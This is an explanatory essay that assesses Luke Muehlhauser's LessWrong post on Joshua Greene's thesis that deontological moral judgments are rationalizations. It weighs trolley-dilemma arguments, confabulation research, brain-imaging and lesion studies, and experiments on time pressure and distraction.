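# Are deontological moral judgments rationalizations? Luke Muehlhauser's post on Joshua Greene

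## What does Muehlhauser's post argue, and what would make a judgment a rationalization?

In 2011, Luke Muehlhauser posted "Are Deontological Moral Judgments Rationalizations?" on LessWrong, a community blog about human reasoning and its errors. The essay summarizes a theory from moral psychology that the psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene argued for in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*. Greene argued that quick emotional reactions drive most judgments that an act is wrong despite its benefits, and that philosophers who defend such judgments with theories of rights and duties are largely rationalizing. A rationalization in this sense is a reason that someone makes up after reaching a judgment and sincerely but mistakenly believes produced it.

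Deontology is the family of moral theories that put rules first, usually in the form of rights and duties, even when those rules sometimes forbid the act with the best results. Consequentialists hold that only results ultimately matter. Utilitarianism is the best-known consequentialist theory, but many psychologists call any judgment "utilitarian" if it can easily be justified by good results, such as "better to save more lives".

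Much of the argument relies on two imagined cases. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. Most people approve of diverting it. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people say this is wrong, although it would also kill one person to save five. Philosophers have looked for a principle that justifies judging the cases differently, while Greene looked for the psychological cause.

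### The post and its hedges

Muehlhauser opens with a 2007 exchange about abortion on the television programme *Hardball*. Chris Matthews asked David O'Steen, the executive director of a pro-life organization, why the movement did not seek a murder penalty for women who have abortions if it believed abortion was murder. O'Steen replied that the movement had never sought criminal penalties against women. When pressed, he said that we do not know what might have forced a woman to have an abortion. When pressed again, he argued that civil penalties and an end to doctors' financial incentives would better protect unborn children.

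Muehlhauser follows the psychologist Robert Kurzban in reading this as moral rationalization, in which the verdict came first and the reasons came later, as needed. Readers of the post offered other explanations. A campaigner can be sure that an act is wrong without having considered the penalty, and can reasonably leave penalties to people who know what reduces the number of abortions. Shifting answers are consistent with those explanations too, so the interview illustrates rationalization but doesn't establish that O'Steen was rationalizing. It is also an odd opening for a thesis about deontological judgments, since O'Steen's final reason was consequentialist.

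According to Greene's dual-process theory, automatic emotional responses drive deontological judgments and controlled reasoning drives consequentialist ones. The two processes conflict in the footbridge case, and most people follow the emotional response. The switch case arouses less emotion, so people judge by the number of lives saved. Muehlhauser then cites evidence from brain scans, patients with brain damage, experiments on distraction, disgust and speed, and differences between people who like to deliberate and people who trust their intuition.

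Muehlhauser writes that the evidence "does not prove the case" but makes the thesis "a decent hypothesis". He then says Greene had a pretty compelling case until March 2011, when Guy Kahane and colleagues published a study suggesting that the brain differences correspond to how intuitive a judgment is, whichever moral theory it favours. He concludes that more studies will have to settle the question, and adds that people may need deontological rules even if Greene is right.

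The turn feels like an afterthought because Muehlhauser added it after a reader raised Kahane's study in the comments. Elsewhere in the thread, he wrote that he "basically" makes the same argument as Greene. He clearly sympathizes with Greene's view, but in the revised essay he claims only that the hypothesis is well supported and faces a serious challenge.

### How Greene gets from emotion to rationalization

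Greene proposes that "deontology" and "consequentialism" name psychological natural kinds, two patterns of moral thinking far older than the theories of Kant or Mill. This is his reply to the objection that a deontological judgment is by definition made out of respect for a moral rule, so a judgment that springs from emotion cannot be one. He gives the analogy of a tropical people whose dictionary defines water as a clear, drinkable liquid. A young explorer finds ice on a mountain, works out that it is a form of water, and shows it to an elder, who objects that it is not liquid. The elder is right about the dictionary definition but misunderstands what water is. Greene suggests that philosophers may misunderstand deontology in the same way.

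He therefore classifies judgments by their content, regardless of who makes them or why. Judith Jarvis Thomson, a deontologist, says that one may divert the trolley in the switch case. Greene still calls this a consequentialist judgment, because counting lives justifies it immediately, while deontologists need elaborate arguments to reach it. He calls the judgment that a surgeon may not take an unwilling donor's organs to save five patients deontological, even though many consequentialists agree with it.

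This makes the hypothesis testable but creates two problems. The first is that deontologists disagree among themselves, so, as a commenter named Alicorn objected, no single answer to a dilemma is "the deontological answer". Muehlhauser added the word "characteristically" in response. The second and larger problem is the gap between ordinary people's verdicts and philosophers' theories. Emotion may drive most people's refusal to push the stranger, but Greene calls it a "further empirical possibility" that emotion also drives the philosophy. Another commenter, Will Newsome, pointed out that philosophers and laypeople could reach the same verdicts by different routes. Muehlhauser answered with an experiment by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in which philosophers, more than other professors or non-academics, adjusted the principles they endorsed to fit intuitions that the experimenters had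 manipulated. The experiment is good evidence that philosophical training does not protect anyone from rationalizing, but it gives no reason to think that deontologists rationalize more than their opponents.

Greene singles out deontology because of the kind of emotion it involves. He grants, following Hume, that every moral judgment probably involves some feeling. In consequentialist thinking, he suggests, feeling works like a currency. It sets how much each harm or benefit counts, and the thinker then weighs them. In deontological thinking it works like an alarm, a flat "don't" or "must" that a person can override but cannot weigh against other considerations. Weighing needs what he calls "cognitive" representations, which are neutral and do not push a person toward any particular action. For example, a driver needs to be able to think about cars and then approach or avoid them as the situation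 demands. Alarms do push a person toward a particular action. They are fast and rigid, and Greene thinks natural selection favoured them because they handle recurring social situations more reliably than reasoning would.

The last part of the argument is that people tend to explain their own behavior. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among several pairs of stockings laid out in a row and to explain their choice. People cited the knit, the sheerness or the elasticity, but the pairs were identical, and a preference for items on the right had actually swayed the choices. Psychologists call such sincere but made-up explanations confabulation, a word Greene uses interchangeably with rationalization.

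He argues that the alarm and the habit together should lead us to expect deontological philosophy, which he calls "a kind of moral confabulation." A person feels that pushing the stranger is out of the question, doesn't know why, and needs words for the feeling. The concept of a right suits that feeling because a right, like an alarm, does not give way when the number of lives at stake changes.

### Alice's dates and the footbridge

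Greene illustrates how to tell a rationalization from a real reason with a fictional friend, Alice, who goes on many dates and reports on each. She praises one man's brilliance and another's humour, and complains that a third is self-absorbed. Then you notice that she has never liked anyone under six foot four and never rejected anyone taller. You can know that she is rationalizing without disputing what she says about the men. You need to find a factor that predicts her judgments and show that it has no plausible connection with the reasons she gives.

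The philosopher Emilian Mihailov points out in *Is Deontology a Moral Confabulation?* that this is not quite enough. Height and wit could both influence Alice, in which case she has only overlooked one of her reasons. To show that she is rationalizing, one must show that wit makes no significant difference to whom she likes. In Greene's story, height predicts whom she likes almost perfectly, which leaves almost nothing for wit to explain, but real evidence about moral judgment is rarely so clear.

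In the footbridge case, an emotional reaction to harming someone at close quarters is supposed to predict the judgment. The stated reasons are that the stranger has a right to life, or that the end does not justify the means. Greene's best evidence that these reasons don't produce the judgment is that the same people don't apply them when the trolley can be diverted onto a side track. The person on that track also has a right to life, and diverting the trolley also sacrifices one person for an end, yet most people approve of it.

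A more careful deontologist will say that the stranger on the bridge is used as a means of stopping the trolley, while the death on the side track is only a side effect. Greene responds with Thomson's loop case, in which the side track rejoins the main line ahead of the five, so diverting the trolley saves them only because it hits the one person and stops. Greene says the consensus is that one may divert the trolley even though that person serves as a means.

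John Mikhail, a legal scholar who studies moral cognition, disputed the consensus in a comment printed with Greene's chapter. In his experiment, only 48 percent of people approved of diverting the trolley when the man's body would stop it, but 62 percent approved when a heavy object behind him would stop it and his death was a side effect. Mikhail attributes the difference to people unconsciously analysing an act into means, ends and side effects, much as speakers parse a sentence without being able to state the grammar. If he is right, "you may not use a person as a means" describes something that shaped the verdict, and a person who gives it as a reason is not confabulating.

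Greene replied that his own version of the loop case drew 73 percent approval, and that a 14-point gap cannot account for the 60-to-80-point gap between the switch and footbridge cases. He also conceded that Mikhail was probably onto something. For the Alice test, this concession means that one of the reasons deontologists give has a modest influence on people's verdicts, so the charge of rationalization can hold only in part for the footbridge case.

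### Three claims in one title

Newsome was at first puzzled about how a *judgment* could be a rationalization, which is fair, because a rationalization is a kind of reason. Another commenter, Wei Dai, explained most clearly what Greene must mean. When a reader objected that the shudder people feel at certain policies is not a confabulation, Wei Dai agreed that the shudder is the intuitive response, and said the confabulation is the rule that someone invents to explain it, such as a right not to be drafted for anything except defence. Muehlhauser confirmed this reading.

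With that settled, the title turns out to cover three separate claims:

- Emotion produced the judgment.
- The reason the person gives did not produce it.
- The judgment is unjustified.

None of these follows from another. Someone might refuse to push the stranger purely because the idea horrifies them, and say so without offering a theory. That judgment is emotional but involves no rationalization. The philosopher Mark Timmons recommends something similar to deontologists in a second comment on the chapter. He suggests they admit that moral judgment rests on sentiment and use reflection to build a theory of duties on it. A made-up reason can also accompany a sound choice, since Alice may have found an excellent partner while being wrong about why she chose him.

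A judgment also isn't bad just because it is fast and automatic. In *Is Deontology a Heuristic*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers the idea that deontological intuitions are mental shortcuts for promoting good consequences, and usually work. If so, they would be mostly correct even by a consequentialist's standards, despite being unreasoned.

Mihailov finds a related ambiguity in the word "rationalization". Sometimes Greene means that deontologists collect their intuitions and look for principles that fit them. That method is fine if the intuitions are reliable, so the objection is to the intuitions. At other times he means that deontologists confabulate, which is an objection to how they give reasons, whether or not their intuitions are reliable.

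### Does the evidence on confabulation carry over?

Mihailov's main objection is that the confabulation experiments bear little resemblance to deontology as Greene describes it. The position of a stocking in a row is a faint cue with no emotional charge. So is the hint in another of Greene's examples, where an experimenter casually set a cord swinging and people solved a puzzle without realizing this had helped them. Greene's cases of patients with memory disorders or disconnected brain hemispheres involve pathology, and may work by a different mechanism. The closest match is a study by Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, whose subjects condemned a harmless act of incest and struggled to give reasons. But unlike Kantian philosophers, those subjects gave up their reasons as soon as the experimenter reminded them of the facts.

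Mihailov goes further and argues that the quiet weighing Greene assigns to consequentialists should be *more* open to confabulation than an alarm-like emotion. Nisbett and Wilson themselves held that people accurately report the cause of a response when it is conspicuous and plausible. An alarm-like emotion is conspicuous by definition, and horror at killing someone with one's bare hands is a very plausible cause of refusing to do it. A 2006 study by Fiery Cushman and colleagues found that people could usually state that physical contact had affected their verdicts. Mihailov also cites older research in which people who had weighed many cues later overrated the influence of minor cues and underrated that of major ones.

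This weakens the analogy with stockings more than it weakens Greene's argument. People can notice an alarm without knowing what set it off. Cushman's subjects could name physical contact as a factor, but they hesitated to endorse it as a moral principle. A person in that position who still wants to condemn the push has a motive to find a more respectable reason, and Greene would expect them to start talking about rights at that point. Whether people do this is an empirical question that none of the confabulation experiments tested. Mihailov concedes that the mismatch with the stocking-type experiments is not decisive.

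Several of Muehlhauser's readers objected that consequentialists rationalize just as much. Vladimir_M wrote that utilitarians "should be the last ones to throw stones", citing welfare economics, where economists of every ideology produce plausible calculations of social benefit that support what they already believed. Greene's partial answer is that a distinctively consequentialist verdict, one that goes against the alarm, can come only from actually working through costs and benefits, because there is no gut feeling in favour of pushing strangers off bridges for the reasoning to cover up. That is plausible for the footbridge case. It is much less plausible for an economist deciding which costs to include, because a prior conviction can influence the calculation at every step, and most real policy disputes resemble the economist's problem more than the trolley's.

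Kant's claim that it would be wrong to lie to a would-be murderer about a friend hiding in your house is a hard case for Greene's thesis, because Kant followed his theory to a conclusion that feels wrong to nearly everyone. Greene admires Kant's integrity and accepts that deontological judgments sometimes come from reasoning, but his thesis concerns how people usually reach them. He adds that modern Kantians find the example embarrassing and try to show that Kant misapplied his own theory. He says that to predict which parts of Kant they will discard, one should "follow the emotions". This criticism has some force, though careful revision of a theory can look the same from outside, since it also involves dropping a principle's worst implications. Greene returned to the example when Muehlhauser emailed him about Kahane's study. He explained that his central claim covers conflicts between rights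 or duties and the greater good, where controlled thinking *typically* supports the greater good.

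## Do brain scans and brain injuries tie deontological judgment to emotion?

Greene's argument depends on the claim that emotion produces most deontological judgments, and his earliest evidence for this came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). The scanner tracks oxygenated blood, which researchers treat as a fairly accurate sign of how active each part of the brain is. The signal is too noisy to compare one answer about a trolley with another, so Greene and his colleagues averaged it across answers to dozens of dilemmas.

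The philosopher Selim Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, describes Greene's brain-scan studies before criticizing the conclusions Greene draws from them. In the 2001 study, nine people were scanned while they answered 14 "personal" dilemmas, which Greene's team chose to resemble the footbridge case, 19 "impersonal" ones, which resembled the switch case, and 20 questions with no moral content, such as which way to steer a turnip harvester. For each one, they pressed a button to call the proposed act "appropriate" or "inappropriate". Nine more people then did the same with a revised set of 22 personal dilemmas. For a second study, published in 2004, the team scanned 32 new people and pooled their results with those of the second nine.

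Personal dilemmas raised activity in several regions that neuroscientists associate with emotion, including the medial prefrontal cortex, the posterior cingulate and, in the larger study, the amygdala. Impersonal dilemmas raised activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the parietal lobe, which people use for abstract reasoning and holding information in mind. Berker, who disputes Greene's conclusions, calls the findings "truly remarkable".

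People who refuse to push the stranger and people who would push are both considering a personal dilemma, so these results, which compare kinds of dilemma, don't compare the two groups. The 2004 study added that comparison, using personal dilemmas that people took a long time to answer. In the best known, the crying-baby dilemma, you and your fellow villagers are hiding from enemy soldiers when your baby starts to cry. Unless you smother the baby, the soldiers will find and kill you all. People disagree about this case, and Greene thought it set a strong emotional reaction against an equally obvious calculation.

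If he was right, hard dilemmas like this should raise activity in the anterior cingulate, which many researchers think registers conflict between responses, and in regions used for self-control. People who approved of the sacrifice should also show more activity in the control regions than people who refused. The team found all of this. It is the most useful imaging result for the theory because it connects controlled thinking with consequentialist *answers*.

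However, the team used each person's response times to sort dilemmas into easy and hard, and the footbridge case usually came out as easy. Kahane and Shackel (2010) point out in *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement* that the hard set therefore tended to exclude the case Greene had set out to explain.

They also question what the control regions were doing. Someone who approves of smothering the baby may have decided that one duty outweighs another, or that enough lives are at stake to override a prohibition. Deontologists reason like this too, and nearly all of them accept that some number of lives would justify killing one person. In *Sidetracked by trolleys*, Kahane (2015) argues that commonsense moral notions explain such answers better than a utilitarian outlook does. Greene can still call the answers consequentialist, since he classifies judgments by content,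 but he can't tell from the scans whether people reached them by adding up welfare or by ranking duties.

### From an active region to an emotion

Brain regions do more than one job, so activity in a region that neuroscientists associate with emotion is weak evidence that a person felt an emotion. For example, Greene's team had counted posterior cingulate activity during personal dilemmas in favour of their theory, but in 2004 they found that activity there predicted *consequentialist* answers to such dilemmas.

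The team acknowledged this and suggested, drawing on Hume, that all action must have some basis in feeling. Berker replies that the dispute is about judgment, not action, and that Greene's later distinction between alarm-like and currency-like emotions seems to rest only on how the dilemmas feel to Greene. Still, Berker thinks the result only "muddies the waters a bit".

In his working notes, *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, Greene (2010) objects that Berker picked one ambiguous result out of 43. He writes that the posterior cingulate takes part in many cognitive tasks, whereas his team had predicted the dorsolateral result. This is a fair defence of the 2004 paper, but if posterior cingulate activity is too ambiguous to show that consequentialist answers involve emotion, it is also too ambiguous to show that personal dilemmas do.

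Even a perfect marker of emotion would not show whether the emotion came before or after the judgment. A person might feel horrified and then conclude that pushing is wrong, or reach that conclusion first and then feel horrified. Only the first order fits Greene's account, and imaging alone cannot establish it. This was one reason Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) studied patients with brain damage in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*.

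### "Me hurt you"

The 2001 comparison also depended on how Greene's team sorted the dilemmas. They called a dilemma personal if the act would probably cause serious bodily harm ("hurt") to a particular person or group ("you") without merely deflecting an existing threat onto someone else ("me"). Pushing the stranger meets all three conditions, but diverting the trolley fails the last because it only redirects an existing threat.

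Berker tests the rule with a case by the philosopher Frances Kamm. A trolley is heading for five people on a giant lazy Susan, a revolving tray. You can push the tray to swing them out of the way, but it will hit and kill a bystander. Kamm thinks pushing it is permissible. That is a consequentialist judgment in Greene's sense, yet the dilemma counts as personal because the push creates a new threat to a particular person. The rule also leaves out much of deontology, which forbids lying and promise-breaking as well as bodily harm.

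Greene had called the rule a "first cut" from the start, and he later conceded that it "does not work" and "is clearly wrong". In the notes he treats it as a replaceable part of the theory, a guess at which features make a case "like the footbridge". His group has since proposed another feature, personal force. The theory can still be right if the first guess was wrong, but the 2001 scan results are harder to defend because they came from comparing two groups of dilemmas sorted by that rule.

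Some of those dilemmas posed no conflict between duty and the greater good. In one, a young architect considers pushing an unpleasant boss off a building and calling it an accident. Utilitarians would condemn this as readily as Kantians would. Kahane and Shackel (2008), in *Do abnormal responses show utilitarian bias?*, had five moral philosophers classify the scenarios that Koenigs's team had adapted from Greene's set. The philosophers saw a choice between a utilitarian and a non-utilitarian option in only 48 percent of the personal scenarios and 45 percent of the impersonal ones.

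Greene answers that he never intended every dilemma to have a utilitarian option, and that the philosophers' standard was too strict. He says the 2001 study aimed to show that both emotion and controlled thinking matter in moral judgment. The study does support that, but it gives much less support to a special connection between emotion and deontology, because some of the brain activity during the personal dilemmas may reflect a revulsion at murder for convenience that everyone shares.

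### Is it deontology or intuition?

Even with better dilemmas, refusing to push in the footbridge case is both the deontological answer and the one most people find immediately compelling, so a brain scan could be picking up either feature. *The neural basis of intuitive and counterintuitive moral judgment* (2011), by Kahane, Wiech and colleagues, describes an attempt to separate the two. This study made Muehlhauser revise his post.

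The team asked 18 people for their unreflective responses to a range of dilemmas and kept those on which at least 12 agreed. The majority gave the deontological answer in eight dilemmas, five of them from Greene's set. They gave the consequentialist answer in ten others, usually because the duty at stake was lighter, such as the duty not to lie. Refusing to lie even to prevent serious harm is deontological, but few people find it intuitive. Sixteen volunteers then answered all 18 dilemmas in a scanner and rated the difficulty of each.

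If deontological judgment is generally automatic and consequentialist judgment generally controlled, whether an answer is deontological or consequentialist should matter more than whether it is intuitive. In the results, intuitiveness mattered more. Volunteers rated counterintuitive answers as more difficult in both sets, but rated deontological and consequentialist answers about equally difficult overall. Counterintuitive answers of either kind were associated with activity in the rostral anterior cingulate, which may reflect emotional conflict, and intuitive answers with activity in visual and premotor areas.

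The most telling analysis began with the regions that were more active when people gave the consequentialist answer to a footbridge-like dilemma. The researchers checked whether the same regions stood out when they compared those answers with answers to the other set:

| Compared with | What differs | Regions that still stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist answers, such as lying to prevent harm | Intuitiveness only | Rostral anterior cingulate, right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, a sensory region and visual cortex |
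| Deontological answers, such as refusing to lie | Content only | Visual cortex |

So the brain activity for pushing the stranger resembled that for refusing to lie more than that for telling a helpful lie. Kahane later called the two patterns "strikingly similar" in *On the Wrong Track*. The team found no significant activity in the dorsolateral and parietal areas that Greene had connected with consequentialist answers. The posterior cingulate was more active for deontological answers, the reverse of Greene's 2004 result.

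The study has its own weaknesses. Its sample was only 16 people, so its failure to find dorsolateral activity is weak evidence against a finding from 41 people. Its main analyses also used a lenient statistical threshold that did not correct for the many places in the brain where a difference could appear by chance. The two sets differ in subject as well as intuitiveness, since one is mostly about killing and the other mostly about duties such as honesty. And "intuitive" here means intuitive to most of the 18 judges. A volunteer who refused to lie may have been following a strong gut feeling against lying rather than overriding an intuition.

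In his email to Muehlhauser, Greene doubted that Kahane's theory was much of an alternative to his own. He has a point about the footbridge case, where both sides expect refusing to push to be the automatic response. They disagree about how far that pattern extends. Greene's claim about what *typically* happens is hard to assess because neither team sampled moral conflicts from ordinary life, where small lies and broken promises are far more common than trolley-style dilemmas.

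Kahane's result also counts against Greene's more ambitious idea that deontology is a psychological natural kind. Volunteers who often gave consequentialist answers in one set of dilemmas were no more likely to do so in the other. With 16 people this is only suggestive, but it fits the view that people have separate attitudes to killing and lying and no general leaning towards duty or results.

Greene's group answered with new data. His 2010 notes describe a scanning study, then unpublished, that compared disapproval of pushing the stranger with disapproval of diverting a trolley away from one person and onto five. Both judgments come naturally to people, but the first went with medial prefrontal activity and the second with dorsolateral activity. This design directly addresses Kahane's objection because it varies the content of the judgment while keeping both answers obvious. In 2014, Joseph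 Paxton, Tommaso Bruni and Greene published an empirical reply. They raised doubts about the behavioural and imaging evidence that Kahane's new dilemmas reversed the usual pattern, and reported positive evidence that the dilemmas did not reverse it.

In *Cold or calculating?* (2013), Wiech and colleagues complicated the dual-process theory's other claim, that reasoning produces consequentialist answers. People who more readily accepted harmful sacrifices scored higher on "need for cognition", a liking for effortful thought, as Greene would expect. They also scored higher on "psychoticism", a trait involving low empathic concern and antisocial tendencies. Only psychoticism was associated with lower activity in a brain region that researchers link to empathy and guilt. Some people may therefore approve of pushing the stranger because they have thought harder about it, and others because the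 idea bothers them less.

### Patients with blunted emotions

If emotion causes people to reject the push, people with impaired emotions should be more willing to accept it. Greene considers studies of such patients the strongest evidence for his theory. In 2005 Mario Mendez and colleagues tested people with frontotemporal dementia, a disease that impairs emotion, on versions of the switch and footbridge cases. By Greene's account, these patients were three times as likely as others to find pushing the man acceptable.

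Koenigs and colleagues studied six people with damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region necessary for normal social emotions. All six had impaired bodily responses to disturbing pictures and reduced empathy, embarrassment and guilt. The researchers compared them with 12 healthy people and 12 patients with brain damage elsewhere. The groups did not differ on impersonal dilemmas, but on personal dilemmas the six patients' odds of endorsing the proposed act were 2.8 times those of the healthy group and 3.3 times those of the other patients.

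The difference came entirely from 13 "high-conflict" dilemmas, on which healthy people disagreed, such as smothering a baby to save a group. In all 13, the patients endorsed the act more often than either comparison group did. They unanimously rejected the proposed act in the eight "low-conflict" dilemmas, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it.

Kahane and Shackel also raised their objection about content here. Their philosophers had found a clear utilitarian choice in only eight of the 13 high-conflict dilemmas. Koenigs's team replied by reanalysing the 15 personal and impersonal scenarios that passed the philosophers' test. The patients gave the utilitarian answer 71 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for healthy people and 49 percent for the other patients. When the choice was between duty and self-interest, the patients were no more willing than anyone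 else to do wrong. The reanalysis convincingly answers the objection and shows that the patients had not simply become callous.

The neuroscientists Jorge Moll and Ricardo de Oliveira-Souza objected that the damage also reached the anterior dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, so the patients might have had trouble with both reasoning and emotion. Greene replied that the patients did well on cognitive tests and had a mean IQ of 106. He also cited a 2007 study in which Elisa Ciaramelli and colleagues got the same result from patients with no dorsolateral damage, and noted that Mendez's patients had no visible damage there.

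The test scores are less uniform than Greene implies, since one of the six patients completed no categories on a standard card-sorting test of executive function. But the results from Ciaramelli's patients largely refute the objection. It is also awkward to use against Greene because, on his view, people *need* the dorsolateral cortex to reach consequentialist answers, so damage there should have made such answers rarer.

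A subtler problem is that Koenigs's team asked patients "Would you…?", which invites a prediction about one's own behaviour. Kahane and Shackel cite an experiment by Jana Schaich Borg and colleagues in which 69 percent of people called footbridge-type acts wrong, but only 8 percent said they would do them. Evidently, many people would not do an act even though they think it permissible. Blunted emotions could therefore make patients more willing to act without changing their view of right and wrong. Mendez's patients answered a question about what is morally acceptable, so the "Would you…?" wording cannot explain all the evidence, but it makes the size of Koenigs's effect hard to interpret.

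The patients had not become consistently utilitarian, either. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Patients with ventromedial damage reject unfair offers more often than healthy people do. Kahane and Shackel see this as an abnormally deontological response, since it punishes unfairness at a cost to both players. Koenigs's team attributes the rejections to poorly controlled anger, which these patients still feel. If that is right, the result supports Greene's view, because a strong emotion is again producing a characteristically deontological choice.

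The case of the surgeon who could take one person's organs to save five fits Greene's theory less well. It was one of the low-conflict dilemmas in which all six patients refused. Koenigs's team proposes that the patients relied on explicit social and moral rules, which they still knew. They may instead have thought about what would happen to hospitals if surgeons did such things. Either way, people with severely reduced guilt and empathy reached the usual deontological verdict without the emotional response that Greene thinks normally drives it.

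## Do experiments on time, distraction and disgust support the theory?

Experimenters can change how people think about a dilemma and see whether their answers change, whereas researchers studying brain scans and injuries can only observe the thinking their subjects happen to do. If Greene's theory is right, deontological answers should come faster than consequentialist ones, and hurrying or distracting people should make consequentialist answers slower or rarer.

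### The 2001 response times

In Greene's first scanning paper, people took an average of 6.8 seconds to call the act in a personal dilemma "appropriate" and 5.0 seconds to call it "inappropriate". Greene's team thought "appropriate" answers took longer because people were working against an emotional response.

In 2009 McGuire, Langdon, Coltheart and Mackenzie reanalyzed the data dilemma by dilemma. Some of the personal "dilemmas" gave no serious reason for doing the harm, such as one in which an architect considers killing an unpleasant boss, and nearly everyone quickly rejected the harm in those cases.

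Suppose, for example, that ten people answer two dilemmas. They split evenly on smothering the crying baby, and each takes seven seconds to answer. All ten reject killing the boss, each after three seconds. The five "appropriate" answers then average seven seconds, and the fifteen "inappropriate" answers about 4.3. Approval looks much slower than disapproval, although the two took equally long on the only dilemma where people disagreed.

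Quinlan and Cohen (2025) report in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* that the predicted pattern disappeared when McGuire's team removed the few dilemmas in which under 5 percent of people had approved of the act.

In *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, Greene (2009) called the reanalysis "an excellent piece of scientific detective-work" and agreed that the response times did not support his theory. He said Liane Young had already pointed out the same problem to him. But he thought McGuire's team had confused the theory with his rule for sorting dilemmas and ignored newer evidence. Two years later, Muehlhauser's post still presented faster deontological judgments as a prediction that experiments had confirmed. It cited a different study and did not mention the reanalysis.

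Later work on response times has not supported the prediction. Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, review research by Jonathan Baron and others which suggests that people take longer to give rare answers. Few people approve of pushing the stranger, so those who do take longer, but when a dilemma divides people evenly, the two answers take about the same time. Baron and Burcu Gürçay pooled 26 experiments and found that response time did not reliably predict which answer a person gave.

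Greene's later data fit this pattern fairly well. He reports that people who often gave consequentialist answers gave them faster than deontological ones, while people who rarely gave them were slower to give them. He suggested that some additional process speeds up the first group. A simpler possibility is that people are quick to give the kind of answer they usually favour.

Quinlan and Cohen also question whether the theory predicts slow consequentialist answers. If the two processes race and the first to finish decides the answer, the emotional one should nearly always win, and nothing would slow the other down. If people wait for both processes to finish, deontological answers should be slow too. Greene has never specified the competition precisely enough to choose between these models.

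### Distraction slows some answers without changing them

Greene replied to McGuire mainly by citing an experiment that he and his colleagues had published in 2008. They gave 82 people dilemmas like the crying-baby case while digits scrolled across the screen. In one condition, people also had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. This extra task, which psychologists call cognitive load, added about 0.75 seconds to consequentialist answers but did not slow deontological ones.

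Greene's team had predicted that cognitive load would make consequentialist answers slower, rarer or both, but it only made them slower. The team suggested that people "were determined to push through" the distraction. Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* objected that this makes sense only if people already knew which answer they wanted. This is a good objection because, if controlled reasoning produces the consequentialist answer, disrupting it should sometimes prevent people from reaching that answer. A delay with no change in the verdict could mean that people were already inclined to save more lives and took longer to check the thought. The article also pointed out that the distraction, a stream of numbers, might interfere specifically with judgments about numbers of lives.

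Muehlhauser correctly reported that distraction slowed consequentialist judgments but left out that it did not make them less common.

Bastien Trémolière and Jean-François Bonnefon avoided the problem with digits by having people remember a pattern of dots. Quinlan and Cohen recount that remembering a complicated pattern reduced approval of killing one person to save five, as Greene would expect, but not of killing one to save 500. Other researchers drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same data. People remembering a simple pattern approved about equally often whether five or 500 lives were at stake. The number made a difference only when the pattern was complicated, which is odd if remembering such a pattern interferes with the process that weighs numbers.

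### Making people hurry or reflect

Muehlhauser cited a 2011 study of speed by Renata Suter and Ralph Hertwig. In one experiment, with 67 people, they put some under time pressure and made the others wait before answering. In a second, with 80 people, they told some to answer quickly and others to deliberate. People in the quick groups gave more deontological answers to high-conflict personal dilemmas, but speed made no difference to impersonal ones. Greene's theory predicts this result, but the samples were small.

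Tinghög and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Half had to answer each of four dilemmas within 35 seconds, and half had to wait 35 seconds before answering. The hurried group gave consequentialist answers 48.6 percent of the time and the delayed group 45.3 percent, which is not a significant difference. In the footbridge case, 25 percent of the hurried group approved of pushing the man, compared with 15 percent of the delayed group. That difference was significant, but the theory predicts that hurried people would approve less often.

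A weakness of this experiment is that 35 seconds may be plenty of time to think. The team used a puzzle about drawing jellybeans from bowls to confirm that time pressure made people more intuitive, but the hurried group had only seven seconds, so the result is little evidence that a longer deadline does the same. Even so, a deadline that was too long would more easily explain finding no effect than finding an effect in the opposite direction.

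The same team tested the effect of cognitive load on 311 students. The rate of consequentialist answers was 46.0 percent under load and 50.7 percent without it, which again was not a significant difference. The only clear effect was in an impersonal dilemma about diverting poisonous fumes.

In 2012 Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Greene tried to encourage reflection by having people first take the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short quiz whose questions have tempting but wrong answers. They reported that people who did so made more consequentialist moral judgments. The study's entry in FORRT's public replication database, *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, lists two failed attempts to repeat it. Cova, Strickland and colleagues reported one in *Estimating the reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy*. They tested 298 people, about three times as many as in the original experiment.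 The other came from a collection of student replications that Boyce and colleagues published in 2023.

Muehlhauser also wrote that people with unusually high working-memory capacity give more consequentialist judgments. He cited a 2008 study of 113 people by Adam Moore and colleagues, but Tinghög and colleagues point out that the study found no such general effect.

### What happens when the experiments are combined

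Results this mixed make it easy to support either side by citing selected studies. A meta-analysis avoids this by combining all the studies that meet fixed criteria and giving more weight to the more precise ones. Two recent meta-analyses cover this question.

The first, published in 2024, combined 68 studies with 14,003 participants. In each study, researchers used distraction, mental fatigue, instructions or time limits to encourage or hinder reflection, then asked for a moral judgment about a sacrificial dilemma. The analysis excluded studies that asked only what people would do, which avoids the ambiguity in Koenigs's "Would you…?" question.

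The overall effect was 0.06 standard deviations in the direction Greene predicts. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.00 to 0.12, and the result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). For comparison, psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small. The estimates for particular groups of studies were also close to zero:

| Studies included | Effect in standard deviations | 95% interval |
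|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.06 | 0.00 to 0.12 |
| Personal dilemmas only | 0.03 | −0.06 to 0.13 |
| High-conflict personal dilemmas only | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Successful check that the manipulation worked | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.21 |
| Peer-reviewed studies | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.14 |
| Theses and other unreviewed studies | −0.05 | −0.24 to 0.14 |

Greene had recommended high-conflict personal dilemmas as the right test of his theory, so the result for those dilemmas is especially damaging. The best evidence in his favour comes from the studies with a successful manipulation check, which suggest that ineffective manipulations may be obscuring a small real effect. However, the results of these studies did not differ significantly from those of the others.

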